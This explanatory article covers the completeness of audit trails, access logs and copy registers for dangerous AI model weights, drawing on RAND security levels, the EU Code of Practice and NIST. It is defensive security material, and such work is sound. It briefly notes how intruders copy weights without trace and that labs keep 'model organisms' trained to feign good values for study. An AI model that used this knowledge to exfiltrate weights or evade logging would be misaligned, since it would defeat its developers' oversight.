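# Completeness of Audit Trails for Access to and Use of Dangerous AI Model Weights

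## What an audit trail for model weights is, and what completeness means

An audit trail for model weights is a time-ordered set of records that lets someone reconstruct who did what to which copy of an AI model. Developers keep these trails for models that could help people cause mass harm, so that they can notice theft or misuse and work out how it happened. A trail's completeness is the share of relevant events that left a usable record in it. Completeness differs from integrity, which means only that nobody has altered or deleted existing records.

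### Weights, checkpoints and derived models

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's output fits a large body of data. In SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who studied the security of weights for the research organisation RAND, call them "a very, very long series of numbers", with up to trillions of entries. When the finished model answers a question, which engineers call inference, the program reads the weights and calculates with them but does not change them.

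Training a large model takes a long time and can go wrong, so engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. They may later fine-tune a checkpoint by training it further on new data, which produces a derived model that behaves differently from its parent. Compressing the weights, merging two models or attaching an adapter (a small file of extra weights) also produces a derived model. One model name can therefore refer to many files, held by different teams on different machines.

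*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would want a model's weights more than anything else a developer owns. The weights contain the result of all the computing power, data and research that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the architecture (the arrangement of the calculations), which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The developer's usage rules and monitoring no longer apply to the stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

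The size of the file in bytes is the number of parameters (individual weights) times the bits used for each, divided by eight. A model with one trillion parameters takes about 1 terabyte (TB) at 8 bits per parameter and 2 TB at 16. Kimi K2, an openly published model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one trillion parameters. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, gives the size of its repository as 958.52 gigabytes (GB), which fits the 8-bit format that vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* lists for it. Mistral (2026) gives 1.05 trillion parameters for its Mistral Large 4, so that model would need a little over 1 TB at 8 bits per parameter or 2 TB at 16.

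The number of bits used to store each parameter is a choice. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but occupies only 1.56 TB, which works out to about four and a half bits per parameter. Willison also relays a developer's report that a 4-bit version of Kimi K2 ran on two computers with 512 GB of memory each. A compressed version still works but is a separate file with its own size and contents, so an audit trail has to cover it as well as the original.

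Model weights are easier to keep records of than most secrets. RAND expected the size of the files to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, whereas an engineer can memorise an architecture and leave with it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between weights and research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are digital files that a developer can isolate. The developer can then list the copies and, in principle, record all access to and use of each one.

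### Which weights count as dangerous

Guarding a copy of a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them, so RAND's study excludes such models. (Kimi and Mistral appear above only to illustrate size.) Among unpublished weights, the obvious candidates for an audit trail are those of models that their developers treat as having reached a threshold of dangerous capability in biology, chemistry or cyber operations. OpenAI's policy, for example, has High and Critical thresholds and requires additional security controls for a model at the Critical level even during development.

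Versions with weakened or missing safeguards belong on the list too, whatever their formal rating. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes several sorts that AI companies keep for internal use. "Helpful-only" models have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and staff use them in safety evaluations. "Model organisms" are models that researchers have trained to misbehave, for instance by feigning good values, so that they can study the behaviour. Companies also fine-tune models on material such as biological data to find out how dangerous malicious actors could make them. Some permissive versions go to vetted outsiders. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4 Cyber for extra cyber capability, with fewer restrictions, and offered it to approved defenders.

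Many of these derived models are made for a single experiment, with no plans for release. The essay points out that they may never be evaluated to determine whether they fall above or below a threshold. An audit trail that covered only models officially labeled "dangerous" would then miss some of the files a thief would most want.

### Five conditions for a usable record

The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, gives several definitions of *audit trail*, some stricter than others. One describes a record of who has accessed a system and what operations they performed. A stricter one describes a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of a sequence of events. A list of logins meets the first definition but may well fail the second, because an investigator who knows that an account was active on Tuesday still cannot tell which file it opened.

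Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, say that an audit trail for a language model should cover every stage of the model's life, keep events in order, expose tampering and be searchable by auditors. For weights, these requirements amount to five conditions that each event must meet, and any one of them can fail while the other four hold.

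1. *The event produced a record.* Some system had to register the event and write it down. If none did, careful storage afterwards is no help.
2. *The record survived.* Organisations delete old logs to save space, and storage fails. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, builds a teaching case around a firm whose AI agent sends emails under a rule that a person must approve each attachment. For one email, the server log that should contain the approval is missing an hour, lost in a storage migration. Nobody can now establish whether the agent broke the rule.
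3. *Nobody altered the record.* An altered entry may still sit in its place and look normal, but it no longer describes the event.
4. *The record identifies a real actor and a specific copy.* An entry under an account that ten people share does not identify a person. An entry with only a model's name does not identify a file. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic sorted its internal models by name, and on the reading in *Closing the AI Security Gap* its internal derivatives of Claude Opus 4.6 all appear under that one heading. This may be adequate for a public report, but in an access log it would leave an investigator guessing which version someone had opened.
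5. *An investigator can find the record.* Ojewale and colleagues describe information about deployed models as scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. All of it may exist and be accurate, and a reviewer may still fail to assemble it.

Small losses at each step compound. If 99 percent of events produce a record, 99 percent of those records survive, and the other three steps each retain 99 percent of what reaches them, the investigator ends up with 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95 percent of the events.

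Copy identity needs particular care because the usual tools identify a file's contents rather than the individual copy. Ojewale and colleagues attach checksums to training events. A checksum is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Two identical copies of a checkpoint therefore have the same checksum, even if one is in a guarded data centre and the other is on a forgotten disk. Their core list of fields includes the actor, the time and the model's identifier, but has no field specifically for the individual copy, so a developer worried about theft would have to add one.

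### Completeness, integrity and the missing denominator

Engineers have good tools for checking that nobody has altered the record. The most common is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so that a later change or deletion breaks the sequence and a checking program can locate the break. An intact chain does not show that every event was recorded, though it is easily mistaken for a complete trail. Ojewale and colleagues write that a successful check establishes that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log". The design of *AuditWeave* (2026), a tamper-evident ledger for data work, likewise relies on systems to record events honestly and does not verify that they do.

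Financial auditors have long distinguished occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event that happened is in the records), and Zhao borrows this distinction from the auditing standard ISA 315. An auditor can test occurrence by checking each entry. But as Zhao writes, "No field reveals an event that was never written," so the auditor can't test completeness the same way.

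Written as a fraction, completeness is

C = R / N

where R is the number of relevant events with a usable record and N is the number that actually took place. Anyone with access to the trail can work out R. Nobody observes N directly. Take a log with 9,990 good entries: if 10,000 events took place, it is 99.9 percent complete, and if 20,000 took place, it is about 50 percent complete. The log is the same file in both cases. Criminologists have the same trouble with crimes that nobody reports, and call the unseen remainder the dark figure. Developers can estimate N from outside the log, for example by planting harmless test events or by comparing the log with a second record from an independent system, but an estimate is all they get.

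Even a good estimate of C can mislead if it combines all types of event. Suppose a model serves a million inference requests in a period in which people make a hundred copies of its weights. If the trail contains every request but only half the copies, its overall completeness is 99.995 percent. That figure is almost no use for judging the risk of theft, so C needs a separate value for each type of event. The missing events are also likely to be worse than the average recorded one, because a person who means to steal a model has a reason to avoid being recorded, and an employee doing routine work mostly does not.

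How much a gap in the trail matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. Zhao classes a claim about a set of actions as contradicted, supported or undecidable. For weights, the claim might be that nobody outside one team read a certain checkpoint in March. One authenticated record of an outsider's read contradicts it, even if half the log is missing. Supporting it is much harder, because it requires evidence that the trail captured every read in March. Without that evidence, a log free of suspicious entries leaves the claim undecidable. Zhao proves, within a formal model, that no one can support a claim of this kind from a record whose completeness is unproven, even if the record is intact. The claim a developer most wants to make, that no one has stolen the weights, is of this kind.

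### Why reading matters most

A thief can steal model weights by copying the file, which leaves the original in place with the same contents and checksum. An inventory can reveal that a vial is missing from a freezer, but counting the owner's copies of a file won't reveal that a thief has made another. SecurityWeek describes how advanced intruders can break in, copy the weights and leave without altering the original, so the owner may never learn of the theft.

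Reading model weights does not change them, so the only evidence of a read is a record that an account or program opened the file, and perhaps a record of egress, meaning data that left the protected network. If both records are missing, an investigator cannot detect the read by examining the weights later. Most other events leave evidence outside the log. Deletion leaves a file missing, tampering changes a checksum, and fine-tuning usually produces a new file. An investigator who examines the storage may therefore find such an event even if the log missed it.

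The read is also one of the last events the developer could record. Once a copy is on the thief's own machines, the developer can't log the inference requests or fine-tuning runs that use it.

Reading is also the most common operation on weights, because a server has to load them before it can run the model. Most entries in a log of reads are therefore legitimate, and a theft may look like any other entry. RAND observes that most uses do not require flexible read access to the full weights, so a developer can place the weights behind interfaces that let staff run the model but resist copying. Full reads then become rarer and easier to notice.

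General-purpose audit designs do not necessarily treat reading the weights as such an important event. The event types that Ojewale and colleagues list include saving a checkpoint, starting a fine-tuning run, changing a deployment and individual inference requests, but not reading or copying the weight file. The list suits their examples, a bank and a hospital that need to know which version of a model gave bad advice. A developer who adopted it unchanged would have a good record of how a dangerous model was made, but very little on who had copied it.

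### Event logs, inventories and notebooks

An audit trail for model weights draws on three kinds of record. One is the event log, though people often use "log" and "audit trail" interchangeably. NIST calls this an *audit log* and defines it as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations in a given period. Machines generate most of it automatically, in great volume.

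An inventory of model weights is a register of all known copies, with the location, custodian and status of each. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies need a comprehensive inventory of their internal models before they can decide which ones require stronger protection. An inventory can uncover a copy that no one remembers making, but it cannot reveal a theft by copying, because every listed copy is still there.

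A notebook records what people did and why. A log entry may show that an account read a checkpoint at 14:02 and wrote a new file at 19:40, but a person has to add that the purpose was to test how much a model could learn about toxins, that a manager had approved the experiment and that the team intended to delete the result within a week. Ojewale and colleagues' design stores this kind of information beside the technical events, in entries for approvals, exceptions and formal statements, each with its owner and stated reasons. A notebook's weakness is that it depends on people to write in it, and to do so honestly.

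The three records overlap enough that comparing them can reveal gaps in each. In the toxin example, the log should contain the read, the register should list the new derived model, and the notebook should explain both. If the register lists a derived model for which the log has no fine-tuning run, the log missed an event. If the log has a read that no notebook entry explains, someone must account for it. Comparing records this way and accounting for every difference is called reconciliation. It works only to the extent that the records are independent. If one faulty program feeds both the log and the register, any event it misses will be absent from both, and comparing them won't reveal the gap.

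## Deciding which events must be recorded

A developer can estimate how complete its audit trail is only after someone has decided which events the trail should contain. Regulators, standards bodies and researchers have published relevant requirements, some about where the weights are and others about who has opened them. None of the requirements discussed below includes a target for completeness.

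### Where the weights are

The European Union's AI Act places obligations on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. Since July 2025 these companies have been able to demonstrate compliance by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts drafted. The code lists the security measures that signatories take for unreleased "model parameters", another name for weights.

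Signatories keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where they store the parameters. They control access to those devices and set up alerts for any copying to devices the company does not administer. They restrict entry to data centres and regularly inspect the sites for unauthorised people and equipment. They also encrypt the parameters and decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep its contents. At least every six months, they check which people and programs have permission to access the parameters.

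The registry is meant to provide accountability over all copies, but the measure covers devices and locations, so a server with one checkpoint and a server with forty could each take up one line. The alert has a similar limit, because copying weights from one managed server to another need not trigger it. The list of measures doesn't include a log of who read the weights. Signatories install software that looks for suspicious activity on all their networks and devices, and this software generates records, but the Code does not specify what those records should contain.

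In the preamble, Samwald and colleagues write that information about a serious incident is often dispersed, and that companies may have lost or overwritten it by the time they learn of the incident. They conclude that companies should track this information in advance. Their reasoning is about incident reports, but it applies equally to access logs, because a company can't go back and log reads it didn't record at the time.

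A signatory to the Code may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must then justify the substitute in a report to the EU's AI Office. Two companies could therefore both comply and still keep quite different records. The security commitment ends when a company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It does not cover models less capable than one that anyone can already download.

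RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls for each stage of an AI system's life, also concentrates on where weights are kept and how they are protected. Its table of controls for model weights recommends encryption, role-based access, checksums, badge systems and a central inventory, but not logging reads of the weights. The inventory covers production models, so a "helpful-only" version made for one experiment could be left out. The table also recommends regular backups, each of which creates another copy to track. The guide discusses monitoring in its final stage, "operate", where it deals mainly with how customers and the public use the live model.

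California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The law lets developers choose their security practices and does not list events they must log.

### Who has opened them

RAND's 2024 study of weight security goes further into logging. It describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers that a system could probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The first four contain requirements for records:

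| Level | Attackers | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Which account accessed the weights, or the storage unit that holds them, and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | All "sensitive interactions", in a store that accepts new entries but no edits; visits to data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Every authorised copy of the full weights, after several people have approved it |
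| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups | Every physical entry to the protected area, on paper and digitally; hardware prevents anyone from editing the monitoring logs |

SL5, for the top-priority operations of the most capable states, adds stricter isolation and supervision but no new kind of log.

The log of access to a storage unit that SL1 requires need not identify which checkpoint an account read, and it does not cover weights kept elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND prohibits this from SL2 upwards.

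SL2 is more useful for choosing events because RAND defines sensitive interactions broadly. They include direct access to the weights, access to code that can reach them, and access to any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. A change to the logging settings therefore counts, even if nobody touches the weights. At SL3, staff check a sample of these interactions by hand while software looks for anomalies.

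RAND compiled its security levels through repeated consultation with experts, and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, which contain the basic logging requirements, and disagreed more about the higher levels. The case for keeping an access log is therefore fairly uncontroversial. RAND wants "all" sensitive interactions in the log, but it offers no way to measure how many the log has missed.

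NIST's SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, has a separate control for choosing which events to log. An organisation selects the types of event, explains why they are adequate for investigating an incident afterwards, and reviews the selection periodically. Each record must show what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. Other controls protect the logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, alteration and deletion, and alert staff if logging fails.

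The catalogue applies to information systems of every kind, so it does not rank opening a checkpoint above opening a spreadsheet. The explanation it requires covers only the choice of event types, and an organisation can choose the right types and still lose many of the entries.

### Anthropic's goal of comprehensive records

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets the broader goal of establishing "comprehensive, centralized records" of all the company's critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. Anthropic intends to have AI analyse the records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The version of 19 October 2026 still lists the goal as open, and the update log has no entry for its completion.

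The public version of the roadmap does not define "critical". Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full text to all full-time employees and its board. An outsider can't tell whether one researcher reading one checkpoint would count as a critical activity. Completeness, C = R / N, can't be calculated until someone defines which events count toward N.

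Anthropic reports that it has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a specific set of weights, and that it now cryptographically signs all its internal token traffic (the text fragments that go into and out of its models). These measures could help tie a use of a model to the right weights, but they would not show who had opened the weight file.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. All four have therefore accepted the registry and the copying alerts, or substitutes that achieve the same objectives. These commitments cover the storage and protection of weights, so they are narrower than Anthropic's goal of recording all critical development work. Meta was not on the list in April 2026.

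### Eleven events

Together, these requirements support a list of eleven events. Reads and copies come directly from RAND's levels. Changes to permissions and logging settings fall under its definition of sensitive interactions. Creating, moving or deleting weights makes a registry out of date, so whoever maintains it needs to know about these events.

Decryption and loading into memory are on the list because of the EU Code. A company that has promised to decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into temporary memory, needs a record of each decryption to show that it kept the promise. The basis for including fine-tuning and sharing is less direct. RAND describes interfaces that let researchers fine-tune a model without reading the weights file themselves, so a log of staff reads alone would miss those runs. RAND also lists on-premises deployment, in which another organisation runs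 the model independently, among the environments where weights need protection.

| Event | What it covers | What an investigator would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Training, compression or merging produces a new weight file | Which earlier files it came from |
| Read | A person or program opens a weight file | Who opened which copy, and how much they read |
| Copy | Someone duplicates a file, including for a backup | Where the duplicate went and who approved it |
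| Move | A file goes to another device or location | Whether the old location still has a copy |
| Decrypt | A key turns an encrypted file into usable weights | Who used the key, and where the usable version went |
| Load into memory | A server takes in the weights to run or train the model | Which server, and when it cleared them |
| Fine-tune | Further training changes the weights | Which model went in and which came out |
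| Share with a partner | An outside organisation receives the weights or direct access to them | Who has custody, and on what terms |
| Delete | Someone removes a copy | Which copy, and whether backups remain |
| Change of permission | Someone gains or loses access | Who granted it, to whom and for how long |
| Change of logging settings | Someone alters what the logs capture, or logging stops | Which events may have gone unrecorded |

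A single action can produce several of these events. When a server starts a model, it reads the file, decrypts it and loads the weights into memory, which makes three events. Copying involves both a read and the creation of a new file. The developer therefore has to decide how to count events before quoting any figure for completeness. Suppose servers start a model 100 times, and the log captures every read and every load but no decryptions. The log is 67 percent complete if the developer counts events, because it has 200 entries out of 300, but 100 percent complete if the developer counts server starts, because every start left at least one entry. If all the entries from one action share an operation number, an investigator can count either way and see which part is missing.

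### One authorised read, field by field

A full record of the 14:02 read in the earlier toxin example might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 88214 | Has a neighbouring entry disappeared? |
| Operation number | 5521 | Which other events belong to the same action? |
| Event type | Read | What happened? |
| Start and end | 3 March 2026, 14:02:11 to 14:10:31 UTC | When did it happen, and how long did it take? |
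| Person | Employee 4417 | Who is responsible? |
| Program | Fine-tuning service | What opened the file on that person's behalf? |
| Origin | Workstation 209 | Where did the request come from? |
| Copy | Register number W-312, copy C | Which individual copy was it? |
| Checksum | 9f3a…c71e | What exactly did the file contain? |
| Amount read | 2 TB of 2 TB | Did the program read the whole file? |
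| Destination | Training server 18 | Which machine received the data? |
| Permission | Rule 77, expires 6 March | Why did the system allow the read? |
| Approval | Request 1093 | Who agreed to it, and for what purpose? |
| Outcome | Completed | Did the read succeed? |
| Recorded by | Storage server 2 | Which system wrote the entry? |

An SL1 log could leave out most of these fields, since RAND specifies only the account and the time at that level. An investigator might be able to start with that minimum but would often need more to finish. In this example, a service opened the file, so its account alone would not identify the researcher. The separate field for the person does, if the service passes on the identity of whoever started the job.

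The log should record how much of the weights was read. RAND warns that even a quarter of them might provide dangerous capabilities, so investigators should not dismiss an incomplete read as a failed one. The log should also include refused requests, because a series of refusals may be the only sign that someone has been trying to reach a checkpoint they had no reason to open.

However it is formatted, the destination field can show only which machine received the data, because the storage server cannot detect what that machine did with it afterwards. To establish that the weights stayed in temporary memory, an investigator needs a second record from the training server, linked to the first by the shared operation number.

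Machines can fill in nearly all these fields. The purpose should be stated in the request for approval, and the log should include only the request's number, because far more people may need to see the log than need to know the details of a toxin experiment.

### How much to log

Logging more events takes more storage and attention, but much of this burden depends on how finely the developer divides the events. A program that reads a 2 TB file in one-megabyte blocks performs two million block reads. At one kilobyte per entry, logging every block would take 2 GB for a single load. One entry for the whole read, with the total amount, takes one kilobyte and is enough to answer nearly all the same questions.

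Individual inference requests are so numerous that volume is a real problem, and they contain users' private text, so they belong in a separate log with its own rules. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, covers such logs in the chapter *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection* of its standard for AI systems. The suggested entries include the time, the user, the model version and a fingerprint of the input, but leave out the prompt and the answer by default. These entries show which version a person used and when, but not whether they asked it for help with a weapon. A developer who wants to investigate misuse would have to keep at least some of the text, which would reduce users' privacy.

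Someone also has to examine the entries. At SL4, RAND wants every communication in the monitoring logs to match one of a small set of well-understood behaviours, with an alert for anything else. It concedes that an organisation may not be able to do this for all its resources and may have to prioritise. Restricting access to the weights makes the task easier. RAND's limits for SL3 are 100 people with access through an interface that restricts output, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies.

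Staff privacy is a stronger objection to broad logging. Entries about access to weights reveal when people work, from which machines and on what projects, and a record of all development activity would reveal much more. RAND found that measures expected to do great harm to productivity, collaboration and culture were the most controversial at its two highest levels. It also recommends telling employees that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, mainly as a deterrent. Telling them is fairer than monitoring them secretly, but the company must still decide how much of their other work to record. Anthropic's broader approach might catch a threat that a list of events would miss, but the narrower list of eleven events intrudes less and gives the developer a definite set of events to count.

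A complete log can itself become a target because it shows where each copy is, who can open it and which checkpoints researchers consider dangerous enough to test. RAND's SL4 calls for developers to treat details of the weight security system as sensitive information. Records of fine-tuning runs may also expose research methods, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include experimental systems among the places where valuable know-how resides. The OWASP chapter recommends encrypting stored logs, restricting access to them and masking sensitive content before it is logged. Developers can also separate the fields, so that an analyst looking for unusual reads sees employee and copy numbers, and only an investigator with approval can match them to names and locations.

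These drawbacks are good reasons to limit the content of inference logs and the monitoring of unrelated work, but weaker reasons to omit any of the eleven events. Once a developer has restricted access and logs one entry per action, even a complete log of access to the weights is small compared with a log of inference requests. Leaving out permission changes, for example, would save very little space, and an investigator who found an unexpected read might be unable to find out who had granted the access.

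## Keeping a register of every copy of the weights

An investigator can learn from the access log that someone duplicated a checkpoint in March, but not whether the duplicate still exists in October. For that, the developer needs a register of all known copies. The EU Code calls for a registry of devices and locations. A register of individual copies takes more work because someone has to give each checkpoint an identity, assign a custodian to each copy, record where it may be, scan storage for unregistered copies, and regularly compare the results with the register.

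### Giving each checkpoint an identity

The weights are identified by a cryptographic hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same value. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number.

A large checkpoint usually consists of many files, so the developer also needs a way to identify the set as a whole. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has a model-signing format that does this with a manifest listing every file and its hash, and a digital signature covering the whole list. NVIDIA uses this format to sign each model version in its public catalogue.

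The safest time to create the manifest is when the training program saves the checkpoint. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a training program that signs a model automatically, using a short-lived certificate tied to the identity of the program or developer. If the same program also adds an entry to the register, nobody has to remember to do it.

Hashing a 2 TB checkpoint takes 33 minutes at an assumed speed of one gigabyte per second. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an unfinished draft standard that expired in October 2026, proposes hashing each layer of a large model separately. A program then hashes the results together in pairs until one value remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. Several machines can share the work, and the layer hashes remain useful if someone later rearranges the files.

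Identical copies share a manifest, so each copy also needs its own label, like "copy C" of W-312 in the earlier example.

### Custodians and locations

The custodian should be a named person who can explain why the copy exists and when the team will delete it. A team name is a poor substitute because teams can merge or dissolve while their files remain. When a custodian leaves the company, someone else has to take over the entry before their account closes. Having a current custodian matters most for models made for a single experiment, since everyone may forget them once the experiment ends.

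The location must include the provider, the data centre or region, the storage system and the path, so that a stranger could find the file. The status might be "in use", "archived", "awaiting deletion" or "deleted". The register should keep entries for deleted copies, because someone may restore one from a backup years later.

Technical limits on where people can put weights make the register easier to keep. Anthropic says one of its controls prevents anyone from writing model weights to storage outside its security perimeter. If the restriction works, most unregistered copies should be inside the perimeter, where the company can look for them.

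### Scanning and reconciling

A scan looks for weights in the storage the developer can reach. Since hashing every file would be slow, the scanner can select likely files by format and size and hash only those. The size threshold has to be low enough to include fragments, because even an incomplete copy may be dangerous.

The developer should compile the list of places to scan from a source other than the register, such as cloud bills or hardware purchase records. A scanner that visits only registered locations can confirm known copies but will miss one on a forgotten server. No scanner can examine unplugged disks, or encrypted archives for which it has no key. The developer should mark these as unscanned so that they aren't mistaken for places where a search found nothing.

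Each comparison between the scan and the register has four possible results:

| Result | Possible explanations | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Registered and found, with the expected hash | The copy is where it should be | Record the date of the check |
| Registered but not found | Someone moved or deleted it, or the scanner could not reach it | Ask the custodian and look for a move or deletion in the log |
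| Found but not registered | A forgotten experiment, an automatic backup or preparation for theft | Restrict access, find out who made it, then register or delete it |
| Found in the right place with a different hash | Conversion, a storage fault or tampering | Compare it with a known good copy and look for the change in the log |

How often to scan depends on how long an unregistered copy is likely to last. If a brief scan runs every *T* days and a copy exists for *d* days, at a time unrelated to the schedule, the chance of finding the copy is *d/T*, up to a maximum of 1. A weekly scan has a 29 percent chance of finding a copy that exists for two days, while a daily scan should find it. Neither is likely to find a copy that exists for ten minutes, so the developer has to rely on the event log for copies that brief.

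### Where copies multiply

The first copies are the training checkpoints. Backup software then copies whatever is in the folders it protects, often on a schedule the training team did not set. Each backup may stay in the archive long after the team deletes the original.

To serve all of a deployed model's users, the developer runs many copies of the final version, called serving replicas. A server may cache the weights on its own disk so that it can restart quickly. While a replica runs, the weights are also in the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that perform the calculations. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so software divides it into shards, which may be spread over several machines.

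Suppose a developer keeps 20 checkpoints of one model and two backups of each, and runs 50 serving replicas of the final version. Each replica has a cached copy on disk. Suppose also that every stored copy consists of 16 shard files and every replica runs on eight accelerators. The number of objects depends on what the developer counts:

| What the developer counts | Calculation | Objects |
|---|---|---:|
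| Different checkpoints | 20 | 20 |
| Checkpoints and backups | 20 + (20 × 2) | 60 |
| All stored copies, including the replicas' caches | 60 + 50 | 110 |
| Stored copies and copies in accelerator memory | 110 + 50 | 160 |
| Stored shard files | 110 × 16 | 1,760 |
| Stored shard files and shards in accelerator memory | 1,760 + (50 × 8) | 2,160 |

At 2 TB per copy, the 110 stored copies take up 220 TB. The original of the final version, its two backups and the 50 caches are 53 copies with the same hash. If the register left out the caches, it would still include all 20 checkpoints but only 55 percent of the stored copies. If the servers had no caches and loaded the weights from central storage straight into memory, the register would need to list only 60 stored copies.

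The register is probably most useful with one entry per stored copy. The manifest can list the shards, so the register does not need 1,760 lines. Copies in memory appear and disappear as servers start and stop, and the developer can track them by logging when weights are loaded and cleared. These copies still matter because someone with access to a running machine may be able to extract the weights from its memory.

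### When the hash no longer matches

A hash identifies an exact sequence of bytes, so a file's hash can change even when the model's weights do not. Re-sharding a model from 16 files into 32 changes every file's hash, and converting the files to another format may too, because the new format can arrange the weights differently or add a header. A developer can recognise the model after either change by hashing each tensor (a named block of weights, such as one part of a layer) instead of each file. This works only if the hashing program always reads the weights in the same order and number format.

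Compression changes the weights. Quantization, the usual method, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Many different originals can round to the same result, so nobody can recover the original exactly from the compressed copy. But a developer who still has the original can repeat the compression and compare the result with the suspect file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined how often this is possible for public models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. Of the 200 most-downloaded collections on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 198 contained usable files, and none of these recorded enough information to meet their standard for reproducing a compressed file bit for bit. All lacked a description of the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to build the compression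 program. GGUF has no field for this information, which partly explains the result.

Liu and Tsai could reproduce some of the files despite missing records. They tried to recreate eight compressed files from four collections that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the main 4-bit format they tested. After they supplied the missing arithmetic setting and, for some models, the exact treatment of each tensor, they matched seven of the eight on one common type of processor and five on another. They could not recreate the calibration data, which guides the rounding, so a developer has to save it when compressing the model.

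A developer compressing its own weights is better placed than these outsiders because it can save every input at the time. Liu and Tsai also found a compiler setting that gave the same output on all the platforms they tested, though it raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 0.06 percent. Sharif's draft would link a compressed copy to its source with a signed record of both hashes, the compression tool and the error in each layer. According to Liu and Tsai, neither this draft nor any other specification they examined requires the record to identify the calibration data.

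If an exact match fails, a developer can compare the weights statistically. Liu and Tsai's tests could distinguish evenly spread tampering from harmless arithmetic differences only when the tampering changed more than a threshold share of the weights, which was as high as about 0.2 percent in their main comparison. The tests also missed a targeted edit. These limits seriously weaken the tests as a check on whether a copy is safe to run, but they matter less for tracing where a file came from, since agreement across nearly all of several billion weights would be hard to explain without a common origin.

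Fine-tuning and merging are harder cases because they can change weights throughout the model:

| Change to the copy | File hash | Tensor hash | Best remaining evidence of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Matches | Matches | None needed |
| Re-sharding, or a new format with the same numbers | Usually fails | Matches | None needed |
| Quantization | Fails | Fails for every rounded tensor | Repeating the compression, or a statistical comparison |
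| Fine-tuning | Fails | Matches only where training left a tensor unchanged | Unchanged tensors, or similarity to the parent's weights |
| Merging | Fails | Usually fails | Similarity to each suspected parent |

An adapter file needs its own entry and a link to the model it modifies. If a developer can query a suspect model but can't obtain its file, it has to rely on the model's behaviour. It might look for a watermark (a pattern deliberately built into the model) or a fingerprint (a distinctive set of responses). This is weaker evidence than a matching hash, because later training may alter the responses and related models may resemble each other. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) includes model provenance and forensics among areas with unsolved technical problems. A developer should therefore record a derived model's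 parent when making it, instead of relying on tests to identify the parent later.

### Copies in other organisations' hands

Part of the register may depend on information from other organisations. In February 2026, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6 as available directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. It also had versions for the US government on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. A developer may control the software that runs on a provider's machines but be unable to inspect the building, the hardware or the provider's staff records.

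Outside evaluators need different levels of access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish black-box access, in which an evaluator sees only the model's outputs, from white-box access, which includes the full weights. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They list risks including model theft, accidental exposure and "access persistence", and recommend time limits on access.

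Evaluators can have white-box access without keeping a copy of the weights at their own office. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose that auditors examine weights in secure reading rooms or through locked-down laptops connected to the developer's systems. This keeps the weights in the developer's custody but is somewhat less convenient for the auditors. If the weights leave the developer's custody, as when a customer runs the model on its own machines, the register needs to record a custodian at the other organisation, the agreed locations and a date for return or deletion.

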